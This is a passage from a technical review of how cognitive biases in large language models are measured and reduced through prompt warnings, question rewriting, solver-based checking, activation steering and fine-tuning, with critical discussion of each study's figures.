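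Hills gives three examples with GPT-4o. In the first, the model paired home and family words with the name Sara and career words with John, then said, when asked the follow-up question, that it had followed gender stereotypes. In the second, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an invented organ, and pointed out only afterwards that the disease appeared to be fictional. In the third, it explained that too much choice puts people off buying, and mentioned the controversy over that finding only after the follow-up question. A large meta-analysis had put the average effect near zero. Hills repeated each example more than ten times with similar results, and found comparable responses from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

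These examples show that a model can often criticise its own answer when asked to, but Hills did not score the final answers, so we can't tell whether they became more accurate. He also did not ask the question after correct answers, and a model that changes its answer whenever someone doubts it would replace some of those with wrong ones.

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed two methods for improving the work of people paid to label data online. Social projection asks workers to answer as they think most people would, and an awareness reminder names a bias and tells them to watch for it. Sumita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for six biases by asking the models to choose the better of two answers. To test for the bandwagon effect, for example, they told the models that 80% of people preferred one of the answers.

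With no remedy, GPT-3.5 picked the answer labeled popular in 52% of pairs. The awareness reminder cut this to 26%, but social projection raised it to 96%. Social projection tells the model to answer as the majority would, so the model naturally agrees when it has just read what the majority thinks. In GPT-4, the reminder cut the effect from 21% to 14%, and social projection raised it to 26%. Most of the other biases were already small and changed little under either method.

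A warning helped these models with the bandwagon effect, although warnings do little for people. One possible reason is that "beware of the bandwagon effect" identifies which sentence in the prompt to ignore. Such a warning is useful only to someone who already knows which bias to expect.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, used five practices that psychologists have tested for reducing prejudice, such as taking the other person's perspective or imagining someone who defies the stereotype. They compared three ways of delivering the same practice to a model: putting a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on such examples, and having the model answer first and then revise by following the practice's steps. The paper is about social bias, but this comparison is useful for reasoning biases too.

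Revision with fine-tuning and revision without it took the top two average ranks across five tests of bias on all three models, ahead of eleven earlier methods. Fine-tuning alone brought only modest gains. The five practices did about equally well, so much of the benefit may have come from taking a second look rather than from the psychology behind each practice. Jhaveri and colleagues got much more from fine-tuning, but they trained on 72,000 examples, compared with 600 here, and measured a different kind of behaviour.

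### Where the comparison with people fails

Considering the opposite takes effort, and people tire of it or forget to do it. With a language model, a developer can include the instruction in every prompt. This usually requires more computation, but not always. Think-in-Opposites lengthened the average turn of the thinking version of Qwen3-8B by 58% but shortened QwQ-32B's by 17%.

People also defend answers they have already given, partly from pride. A model has no reputation to protect, but it may still stick to an earlier answer because that answer is part of the text it is continuing. The developer can delete the answer and ask again, or give the problem to a fresh copy of the model, whereas a person can't be made to forget an earlier answer.

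The biggest difference between debiasing people and debiasing language models is retraining. Developers can train a model on 72,000 examples, check whether its arithmetic has suffered, and undo the training if it has, which psychologists can't do with people. But people may get more from each hour of training. Students in the Challenger study applied what they learned in a single session to an unfamiliar business case weeks later, whereas Qwen3-8B barely improved at a similar game with objects after training on 1,600 number games.

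Remedies designed for people counter human biases, which a model may not share. One of Fischhoff's strategies is to tell people which way a bias pushes them so they can compensate, though even people sometimes overcorrect. Framing moved the models in Kraishan's tests in the opposite direction from people, so telling those models to resist the human effect could push them further from the right answer. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of a bias in the particular model before using such a remedy.

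## Correcting a bias with prompts and outside checkers

Most prompts written to correct biases in language models do not specify the direction of the bias. Some warn the model about bias in general, and others ask it to act as a rational thinker or give it a procedure or worked examples. The most successful have the model rewrite the question before answering it. When logic determines the answer, a developer can also have a program make the judgement instead of the model.

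### Warnings

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, tested whether a warning in the prompt reduces bias in university admissions decisions. They showed each model a student's profile and asked either whether it would admit the student or whether it would reject the student. The share admitted should be the same either way, but GPT-4 admitted 37.5% when asked about admitting and 78% when asked about rejecting. A habit of answering "no" would produce this gap, because "no" turns a student away under the first question and admits the student under the second. Adding the sentence "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias" widened GPT-4's gap from 40.5 to 47 points but narrowed GPT-3.5's from 16.5 to 3.5.

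Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, tried a nearly identical warning on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement from a Federal Reserve meeting favours tighter or looser monetary policy. They added three statements that favoured the wrong answer: that 70% of the questions had that answer, that most people chose it, and that picking the other option and being wrong would be severely punished. They tested each statement alone and all three together. The warning raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the finance questions from 61.5% to 72%. On medical questions with all three statements, GPT-4o got every answer wrong with or without the warning.

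### Roles and procedures

Bini and colleagues put one sentence before their questions, telling the model to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility theory. Across their twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, though the second gain was only marginally significant. These gains are small, since more than half of the answers to many preference questions were human-like without the prompt.

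With the role, models also described their reasoning as analytical rather than intuitive 11.4 points more often. After Bini and colleagues controlled for this and for the models' stated confidence, the role had almost no effect on preference answers. The role may therefore work mainly by getting a model to calculate, although a model's description of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

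A further prompt told the model to list the possible levels of wealth for each option, give each level a utility, multiply by the probabilities and add up the results. On three questions about risk, this did not significantly improve on assigning the role alone, and the estimated effect was negative. The prompt also required a utility function that favours caution, which may not match a client's preferences.

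The last version followed the role with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings on human choices under risk and an instruction to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by 29 percentage points compared with the role alone, and human-like answers rose by 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The description of how people choose may instead have led the models to choose the same way, despite the instruction. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that accurate information about a bias can make the bias worse.

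### Worked examples

Echterhoff and colleagues also showed models an example of a bad decision, introduced with "Here is an example of incorrect behavior. Try to avoid this behavior", followed by an example of a good one. In the bad example for framing, the same student received different decisions under the two questions. With both examples in the prompt, GPT-4's gap between the two questions grew from 40.5 to 57 points.

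Some prompts appeared to remove a bias only because the model gave almost everyone the same answer. With a single example, Llama 2 7B admitted 99.6% of students under one question and 100% under the other, which nearly closed the gap. GPT-3.5 closed its gap between men and women on a question about mathematical ability by judging almost nobody good at maths.

In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, examples of biased and unbiased answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the finance questions from 61.5% to 24.5%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the examples seem to have made the model follow the misleading sentences more often. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved from 62% to 70.3%. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that a decision bias is hard to illustrate briefly, and that long examples can change a prompt so much that the model stops following the original instructions. Lampinen and colleagues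 got good results from examples on simple inferences, which are much easier to illustrate.

### Rewriting the question

Echterhoff and colleagues' own method, self-help, has the model rewrite the prompt "such that a reviewer would not be biased by cognitive bias" and then answer the new version. With self-help, GPT-4 admitted 27% of students under one question and 28% under the other, close to the 30% that the prompt gave as the programme's usual rate. GPT-3.5 overcorrected, going from a 16.5-point gap in one direction to an 8-point gap in the other.

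Models differ in how well they edit biasing wording out of prompts. GPT-4 left the wording that caused the framing effect in 2.7% of prompts, while GPT-3.5 left it in 17.2%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest having a stronger model rewrite the prompts for a weaker one.

Self-help cannot remove a trigger that lies in the model's own earlier answers. To test for this anchoring, Echterhoff and colleagues had each model judge students one after another while it could see its previous decisions. They then showed the model the full list and let it change any decision that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of its decisions, and the two Llama 2 models changed 40% and 52%. Changes on that scale suggest the Llama models were deciding inconsistently rather than correcting a bias.

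Lyu and colleagues found that rewriting the question once often leaves some triggers in place. In one example, the model deleted the false 70% figure but kept the sentence about what most people think, and then gave the wrong answer. Their method uses three prompts, in which the model checks each sentence of the question for bias, names the biases it finds, and rewrites the question. The model repeats this cycle until it finds no bias. The table gives accuracy on the finance questions, averaged over each of the three misleading sentences alone and all three together.

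| Model | Plain prompt | Warning | Worked examples | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.4% | 54.9% | 36.2% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 72.0% | 24.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 86.6% | 71.0% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Repeated rewriting had the highest average for every model, and it did so on medical and legal questions too. For GPT-4o it was barely better than a single rewrite, and with only 100 questions per condition the difference could be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning left GPT-4o's average on the finance questions unchanged at 61.5%. In one example, a model noted that Mexico and Brazil were raising interest rates but still called the policy expansionary, as the 70% figure suggested.

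These tests favour rewriting because the misleading sentences were false or irrelevant by design, so deleting them could only help. In real questions, a statement that 70% of cases turn out a certain way may be a true base rate, and one kind of mistake may really carry a severe penalty. A model that deletes such information as a source of bias would give worse advice, and neither study tests for this.

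### Asking the model to correct itself

A user can also wait for the answer and then ask the model to reconsider it. Hills did this with the question "could you be wrong?" but did not score the results. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored self-correction on six tests of social bias and two of general ability. Llama-3.1-8B's average across all eight fell 9.5 points, from 52.3 to 42.8, and its average on the six bias tests fell about 9.2 points. Its score on one bias test improved from 33.5 to 57.8, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81.8% to 67.2%. Three other models lost between 6.5 and 13.5 points on average.

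Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They made models begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the claim that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. In 12 to 33% of cases the model later wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", yet it usually went on to justify the stereotype. A model that corrects itself still has the biased text in its context, unlike a model that answers a rewritten question. Raj and colleagues got better results on social bias by giving models specific steps for revising, so the poor results may apply mainly to general requests to try again.

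### Handing the logic to a program

A more drastic way to judge an argument is to have the model only translate it into a formal language, then have a program work out whether the conclusion follows. The program cannot favour believable conclusions because it has no information about the world.

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) describe a tool of this kind, LogicGuide, in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. The model first writes the assumptions and the goal as formulas. Whenever it starts a reasoning step, a theorem prover lists everything that follows from the formulas so far, and the model must choose from that list. Without LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 called nearly every syllogism with a believable conclusion valid, so their accuracy was close to chance. With it, they were nearly always right, whether the conclusions were believable, unbelievable or about invented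 things. LLaMA 13B, a weaker model, reached only 60 to 77% accuracy with the tool because it often wrote the wrong formulas.

Several teams in the 2026 SemEval contest went further and left the whole decision to the program. Kartáč and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters to translate each sentence into first-order logic, a notation for statements such as "for every x, if x is a bird, x is an animal". A theorem prover then decided whether the argument was valid. On 500 of the contest's training items, accuracy rose from 84.2% for the model alone to 95.8%, and the content effect fell from 14.7 to 2.3. When the same model judged the formulas itself, it did worse than on the original sentences, with 79.2% accuracy and a content effect of 20.2. The formulas still contained words such as "bird", so translation alone did not hide the subject matter.

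In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash replace the words in each argument with letters, giving forms such as "All B are A". A short program then looked the pattern up among the 24 valid forms of syllogism. This gave a perfect score on the English test, as did a similar lookup by Fu, He and colleagues (2026). But Gemini had scored 98.4% without the program, with a content effect of 2.1. An unbiased model that accurate would show a content effect about that large by chance on a test of that size, so there may have been no bias left to remove.

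### Errors in translation

A program that checks the formulas doesn't check whether they match the original argument. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with an argument about housecats that concludes that all cats are animals. Their rewritten version concludes that all cats are felines, and it adds the premise that all felines are animals, which is true but not in the original. Both versions are invalid, so the verdict is correct only by luck. A model that adds familiar facts in this way could reintroduce the content effect during translation, where the program can't detect it.

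Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, measured how much these errors matter. Their solver judged translations written by open models, mainly Llama 4 Maverick. On its own, it was right on 74.7% of the 960 arguments, compared with 93.4% for a vote among five combinations of model and prompt. The solver accepted only 52% of the valid arguments but rejected 98% of the invalid ones, because a single translation error usually makes a valid argument invalid but leaves an invalid one invalid. In one such error, the translation turned "There are no humans that are not made of glass" into a claim that no humans are made of glass.

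The solver's content effect was 26.3, far above the vote's 3.4, but this mostly reflects its tendency to answer "invalid". Believability hardly affected its accuracy. On valid arguments, the solver was right 50.5% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 53.9% when it was unbelievable. On invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%.

Akinfaderin and Diallo got their best result by using the solver only when the five votes split three to two, which happened on 76 arguments. The solver overruled the majority on 30 of them and was right 19 times, which raised overall accuracy to 94.3%. Nineteen out of 30 could easily be luck, so the benefit is uncertain.

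Some sentences have no single correct translation. Kartáč and colleagues' system translated "It is not true that any flower is a plant" as "not every flower is a plant", but the answer key had "no flower is a plant". Poesia and colleagues expect their method to work better in fields with a regular logical structure, such as law, than on ordinary language.

If the model produces the final answer, it can also override the program. In one of LogicGuide's problems, the premises implied that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. GPT-3.5 derived this correctly with the tool, then wrote that it contradicted Sam being a snake and stopped.

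### Where no program can check the answer

A solver can check only whether a conclusion follows from the premises, so it would accept that Anne must be in Stockholm because she isn't in Sweden if the premises implied it. Other programs may be able to answer other questions that have a computable answer. For example, a few lines of code can apply Bayes' rule to a medical test when the prompt gives the figures, or fit a simple rule to a series of numbers and forecast the next one.

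Code can put both wordings of a question to the model and flag any case where the answers differ. This would catch a framing effect but not show which answer is better, because no program can determine how much to spend on a promotion or whether a patient should have an operation.

### When a prompt is enough

A prompt is enough when the trigger is a separate piece of text that the model can remove without losing information, such as a stranger's guess at the answer. Having the model rewrite the question without the trigger has the best evidence in these cases, particularly with strong models. It should also work whichever stage of training the bias came from, because the model no longer sees the trigger when it answers. Warning the model or telling it to play a rational role takes almost no effort, but the effects are small or unpredictable, so developers should test these prompts on the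 intended model and task, including cases where the suspicious sentence is true and relevant.

Choosing a different model may reduce bias more than any change in the prompt's wording. In the tests by Knipper and colleagues, larger models reduced bias by up to 39.5%, more than twice the largest reduction from adding detail to the prompt. Most of the results on prompts come from models released between 2022 and 2024, and some newer models may not need such prompts.

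Prompts are least promising when the information that triggers a bias is also needed to answer the question. A forecast of a company's profits should take account of the recent trend, so rewriting the question cannot remove the trend. Gao and colleagues found that prompts did not remove extrapolation bias. If no program can make the forecast instead, the developer has to change how the model processes the trend.

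## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations and leaves the prompt unchanged. In principle, this suits biases triggered by information the model also needs for its answer, such as the recent trend in a forecast. So far, researchers have tried it mainly on syllogisms and misleading hints. Several of their methods reduce the bias, but some of the largest gains may come from a classifier that works out the right answer and pushes the model towards it.

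### How to build a steering vector

The usual recipe is called contrastive activation addition. Valentino and colleagues applied it to the content effect in four steps.

1. They ran a model on 2,400 syllogisms and separated the ones it judged correctly from the ones it got wrong.
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, averaged them within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

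   v = (average activation for right answers) − (average activation for wrong answers)

3. They chose where in the network to intervene. For this they trained a linear probe on each layer, which is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the input from the activations. The probes predicted validity and plausibility best in the third quarter of the layers, so that is where they steered.
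4. When the model read a new argument, they added the vector to its activations:

   h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the steered one, and α sets the steering strength. At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, and a negative α steers it in the opposite direction. Valentino and colleagues tried values from −3 to 3 for each model and kept the one with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. They seem to have chosen α using the test arguments, so the gains below are probably a little too high.

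| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% | 77.8% | 14.4 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
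| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

Llama 3.2 1B improved most, but its accuracy before steering was not far above chance. Accuracy changed by at most about two points in the other models, except Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no steering strength did better than no steering.

Steering still did better than four worked examples in the prompt, which raised the content effect in six of the eight models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the examples raised it from 14.4 to 65.1 and cut accuracy to 51.9%. Adding a steering vector brought accuracy back up to 72.7%.

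### Why a fixed vector fails on some models

Valentino and colleagues found that the sign of α mostly determined which verdict the model favoured. A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α raised it on invalid ones. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B did best with a negative α, which pushed them towards the activations that had accompanied wrong answers. The vector therefore can't be a general direction for sound reasoning.

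Steering a model towards one verdict by a fixed amount can correct a general tendency to say "valid" or "invalid" too often, but not a pure content effect. Pushing towards "valid" helps on valid arguments with absurd conclusions but does harm on invalid ones with believable conclusions. Part of the large improvement in Llama 3.2 1B may therefore come from reducing a general bias towards "invalid", which Valentino and colleagues' measure also counts as a content effect.

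### Letting a classifier choose the direction

The obvious next step is to choose the sign of α separately for each argument. Valentino and colleagues' method for this, K-CAST, stores the activations of the training syllogisms, each with a label for valid or invalid. For a new argument it finds the k stored activations that are most similar and takes a majority vote. The vote ŷ is 1 for valid and −1 for invalid, and the steering becomes

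h′ = h − ŷαv

On Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that had not responded to a fixed vector, K-CAST raised accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. A simpler version, which compares the new activation with the average for valid arguments and the average for invalid ones, reached only 81.0% accuracy. On Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST left accuracy at 85.3% and cut the content effect from 7.1 to 5.2.

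K-CAST first guesses the right answer by a vote and then pushes the model towards that guess. If the push is strong enough, the model will repeat the guess. Valentino and colleagues compare K-CAST with the unsteered model and with the simpler version, but not with the vote on its own, so their results can't show how much the model contributes. In similar experiments on three other models, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports about 95% accuracy in English for a classifier that predicts validity from the activations. If the vote on Llama 3.2 3B was nearly as accurate, a developer could have used it directly instead of steering.

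The vote may also work by recognising logical forms. The test arguments seem to use the same forms as the training arguments, so a new argument's nearest neighbours may share its form and therefore its validity. Holding some forms out of the training set would show whether the vote is accurate on unfamiliar forms. Steering with deliberately wrong votes would show how easily steering overrides the model.

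### Steering towards an argument without content

*Abstract Activation Spaces* replaces the fixed vector with small neural networks, one for each of five or six layers in the middle of the model. The researchers wrote every syllogism twice, once with ordinary words ("All flowers need water") and once with letters ("All X need Y"). Each network learned to predict the activation for a lettered version from the activation for the worded one. Training moved its predictions toward the activation for a lettered argument that had the same validity and that the model had judged correctly, and away from the activations for lettered arguments with the opposite validity.

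To use the method, the model reads the argument twice. The small networks make their predictions after the first reading, and during the second reading the researchers blend each prediction ĥ into the activations:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ

The strength α rises from zero at the start of the argument to its maximum at the end. Steering this way raised average bias-penalised accuracy (accuracy multiplied by one minus the belief gap) from 58.1 to 97.0 in English across six models, including Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. Mistral 7B's score rose from 30.2 to 96.1, compared with 34.3 using step-by-step reasoning. The small networks were trained only on English, but the average also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, such as French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

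If steering only removed the influence of content, a steered model should do no better on worded arguments than the same model does on lettered ones. But in English, all six models did better, by 4 to 17%. The researchers suggest that the small networks filter out noise. A simpler explanation is that the networks learned to recognise valid arguments, since their training targets depended on the validity labels.

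Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the true labels to choose between them, and accuracy reached about 100% in the widely used languages. So this kind of steering can impose whatever verdict it is given. They also balanced their training and test sets by validity but not by logical form, so the networks had probably met all 24 forms in training. The translations keep the same forms, so they don't test whether the networks work on new ones either.

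Bertolazzi and colleagues built a steering vector without using validity labels. They averaged a model's activations while it judged whether arguments were valid, did the same while it judged whether statements were true, and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations while the model judged new arguments. When Qwen3-14B answered without step-by-step reasoning, its belief gap fell from 21.3 points to 4.3. In Qwen2.5-32B, the gap fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

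These figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on arguments where logic and belief conflict, and fell from about 99% to 86% where they agree. The model had been getting many of the latter right by relying on whether the conclusion was believable, and steering removed that advantage without making it much better at logic.

### Damage to other abilities

A steering vector made for one task stays active during every other task unless someone switches it off. Valentino and colleagues measured how much steering worsened text prediction in three of their models. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by 2% on English text for Llama 3.2 1B, 4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 9% for Gemma 2 9B. On Chinese text, Gemma's perplexity rose by 12%.

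They also tested the vectors on two other sets of reasoning problems. ProntoQA tests deduction from a longer list of premises, and RULEBREAKERS contains arguments that call for world knowledge, like the one about Anne in Stockholm.

| Model | ProntoQA before | ProntoQA after | RULEBREAKERS before | RULEBREAKERS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% | 53.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% | 52.2% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
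| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

Gemma lost ten points on ProntoQA, or 16% of its original score, which left it close to chance on true-or-false questions. Steering had not improved its accuracy on syllogisms either. Llama and Qwen improved slightly on ProntoQA, but their starting scores were so low that these gains are weak evidence that the vector improves deduction. Steering still worked about as well on Llama 3.2 1B when GPT-4.5 paraphrased the instructions in the prompts.

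The small networks in *Abstract Activation Spaces* raised perplexity by at most 5% at their best steering strengths, but scores fell sharply on factual exam subjects such as geography and biology. They fell less on subjects such as formal logic. The researchers point out that a developer can turn the steering off for other tasks, but a chatbot would then need a reliable way to detect when a user is asking about logical form.

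### When a random vector works just as well

Huang and colleagues tried steering on a wider range of biases in two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They tested biases of judgement such as anchoring, sensitivity to the order of two items being compared (which they class as information processing), social stereotypes, and a tendency to choose the first option.

The first experiment used linear probes to distinguish prompts with a bias trigger from control prompts. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, even at the network's earliest layer. This was a warning sign, because a network has done very little processing by then. The probes were detecting an instruction to think carefully that appeared only in the control prompts.

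Huang and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts that all included a passage about a mental shortcut, either encouraging the model to trust it or warning that it was unreliable. The probes still averaged 97.8%. But the two passages use different words, so the probes may be detecting the advice in the prompt rather than a bias in the model.

Huang and colleagues steered the models by subtracting the difference between the average activations for the two versions. At the best settings, this cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. They then repeated the experiment with 100 random vectors of the same length, at a single strength of 1.5. The learned vector did not differ statistically significantly from the random ones in any of the eight combinations of model and bias family, and in three of them the random vectors did slightly better. Huang and colleagues stress that the learned vectors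 did better on average, but only by 1.6%. Vectors built for one family of biases also worked about as well on the other families.

A random push to a model's activations may reduce measured bias just by disrupting the model, so that it gives fewer sensible answers of any kind. In early trials, accuracy on ten very easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, fell from 100% to zero at strengths of 1 and above.

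Huang and colleagues also used stronger steering to get the reductions of 26 to 32% than they used to measure the effect on other abilities. For that measurement, they chose strengths at which a model kept at least half of its accuracy on simple questions, then ran 25 standard tests. Most of these strengths were much lower and reduced bias much less.

| Bias family | Llama: bias reduction | Llama: change on other tests | Qwen: bias reduction | Qwen: change on other tests |
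|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 6.2% | +0.1 points | 13.5% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 4.7% | +0.3 points | 12.8% | −10.8 points |
| Social stereotypes | 8.7% | −0.9 points | 14.3% | −0.3 points |
| Choosing the first option | 7.1% | 0.0 points | 15.1% | −1.1 points |

Qwen lost 19 points on average when steered with the vector for judgement biases, and about 50 on one medical exam. Llama lost almost no points, but its bias hardly changed either.

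Huang and colleagues argue that biases of judgement and information processing are deep habits that need strong steering, while the other two families are shallower products of later tuning. Qwen's results fit this better than Llama's. The results with random vectors weaken the argument for both models, because the families may differ only in how easily any disturbance changes the answers.

### Steering against misleading hints

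Gupta and colleagues got clearer results with cue-induced bias. As in their tests of base models, they built a vector for each cue from the difference between switched and resisted cases, but this time they used the tuned models' own activations. They subtracted the vector at every layer, at the last token before the answer. They again tested each vector on a dataset not used to build it, and chose the strength that corrected the most switched answers while preserving at least 90% of the answers that had stayed correct.

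| Model | Switched answers corrected | Right answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 96.4% |

The learned vectors did 4 to 31 times better than a random vector of the same strength, which corrected under 5% of switched answers in every model. They were also partly specific to the cue. In Llama, at a higher strength, the vector built from the same cue corrected 29.2% of switched answers, compared with 21.9% for vectors built from other cues and 0.8% for a random vector.

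The practical benefit is small, because steering also spoils some answers. If the average rates held across all of Qwen's cases, steering would correct about 740 switched answers and spoil about 620 right ones. It also made 2 to 6% of the correct answers wrong on questions without any misleading cue. Most real prompts contain no such cue, so always applying this vector would probably increase mistakes overall. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying it only when a detector finds signs of the bias.

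The steering vectors may not work on models that reason before answering. All the tests required a single-letter answer, and in a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, the equivalent direction was much weaker and almost unrelated to the original one.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

Steering can improve a model's behaviour on average while making it worse on many inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which the standard method shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs. Braun (2026) investigated why by steering Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 kinds of behaviour in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

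The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two examples in each training pair. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Developers can check both conditions before steering. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple a description of a behaviour, which fits the failure of a fixed vector on the content effect.

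Small tests can also make steering look better than it is. In *Beacon* (2025), steering raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from 66.67% to 75.76%. The test had only 45 questions, so the gain is about four answers. A score of 75.76% matches 25 correct out of 33 but is impossible with 45 questions, so some of the steered model's answers may not have been counted.

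### What steering can show about the cause

Steering is an experiment on the network, so it can give better evidence of cause than a correlation between activations and answers. If a learned vector changes the answers much more than random vectors do, then something along that direction affects the answer at that point in the network. Gupta and colleagues' vectors changed answers much more than random vectors did, but Huang and colleagues' did not. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that a vector for plausibility can flip a model's judgement of validity, which is good evidence that plausibility and validity are linked inside the model.

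Successful steering doesn't show whether pretraining produced a bias or tuning brought it out. Steering has reduced both cue-following, which Gupta and colleagues attribute mainly to tuning, and the content effect, which Lampinen and colleagues had already found in a base model. Gupta and colleagues base their attribution on a comparison of base and tuned models, not on steering. A vector can also correct an answer without reversing whatever caused the mistake, for example by pushing the model towards a classifier's prediction.

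Bertolazzi and colleagues say they can't explain why models confuse validity with plausibility. They suspect the cause is the training text, because most valid arguments that people write have true premises. Testing this would mean training a model on text with many more valid arguments from false premises and checking whether its judgements of validity still followed plausibility.

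## Fine-tuning on corrected examples

Fine-tuning builds a correction into the weights, so the model doesn't need a steering vector each time it runs. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the journal version of their study, Lampinen and colleagues suspect that fully consistent reasoning would require a change in training. The hard part is finding good examples. The correct answers can come from a formula, the rules of logic, the model's own responses to questions that don't trigger the bias, or a program that reasons ideally.

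### From a formula to a tuned model

The procedure of Gao and colleagues would suit any bias with a computable right answer. They began with a rational benchmark. Their number series have a long-run average of 0, so each value is ρ times the one before, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20. Nobody can predict the noise, which averages zero, so the best forecast h steps ahead is

ρ^h · x_t

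where x_t is the latest value. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 0.2 × 50 = 10, and the best forecast of the one after is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

They then generated 128 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1. With 40 forecasting rounds per series, this gave about 30,000 training examples. Each prompt lists the latest 40 values and asks how much the series will change in the next two steps, so in the example above the right answer for the next step is −40. The target is always the best forecast rather than the value that actually came next, which would include unpredictable noise.

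The developer uses a validation set of series to decide when to stop training and a test set to measure the result, and does not adjust the weights on either set.

The matrices that LoRA adds come in pairs, with two thin ones, A and B, beside each frozen weight matrix W₀. For an input x, the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with a shorter side of 16 have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ so that the model runs at its original speed.

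Training a model for too long makes it fit the training examples better but perform worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues therefore stopped training when performance on the validation set no longer improved, and kept the best version.

### What the corrected forecasts changed

To measure overreaction, Gao and colleagues collected two forecasts of each value, one from two steps before and one from one step before. The difference between them is the revision. They then fitted the equation

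outcome − latest forecast = a + b · revision

For a rational forecaster, b is zero, because nothing known at the time of the forecast predicts its error. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the model first expects a value of 0, then raises its forecast to 30 after seeing 50. The outcome will be 10 on average, so a revision of +30 comes with an average error of −20, and b is about −0.67.

| ρ | Original Qwen3-32B | Told to be a rational investor | Warned about extrapolation | After fine-tuning |
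|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Telling the model to be "a sophisticated rational investor" changed almost nothing. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it reduced b by 42% when ρ was 1 but by only 4% when ρ was 0, where the bias was worst. After fine-tuning, none of the six coefficients differed significantly from zero.

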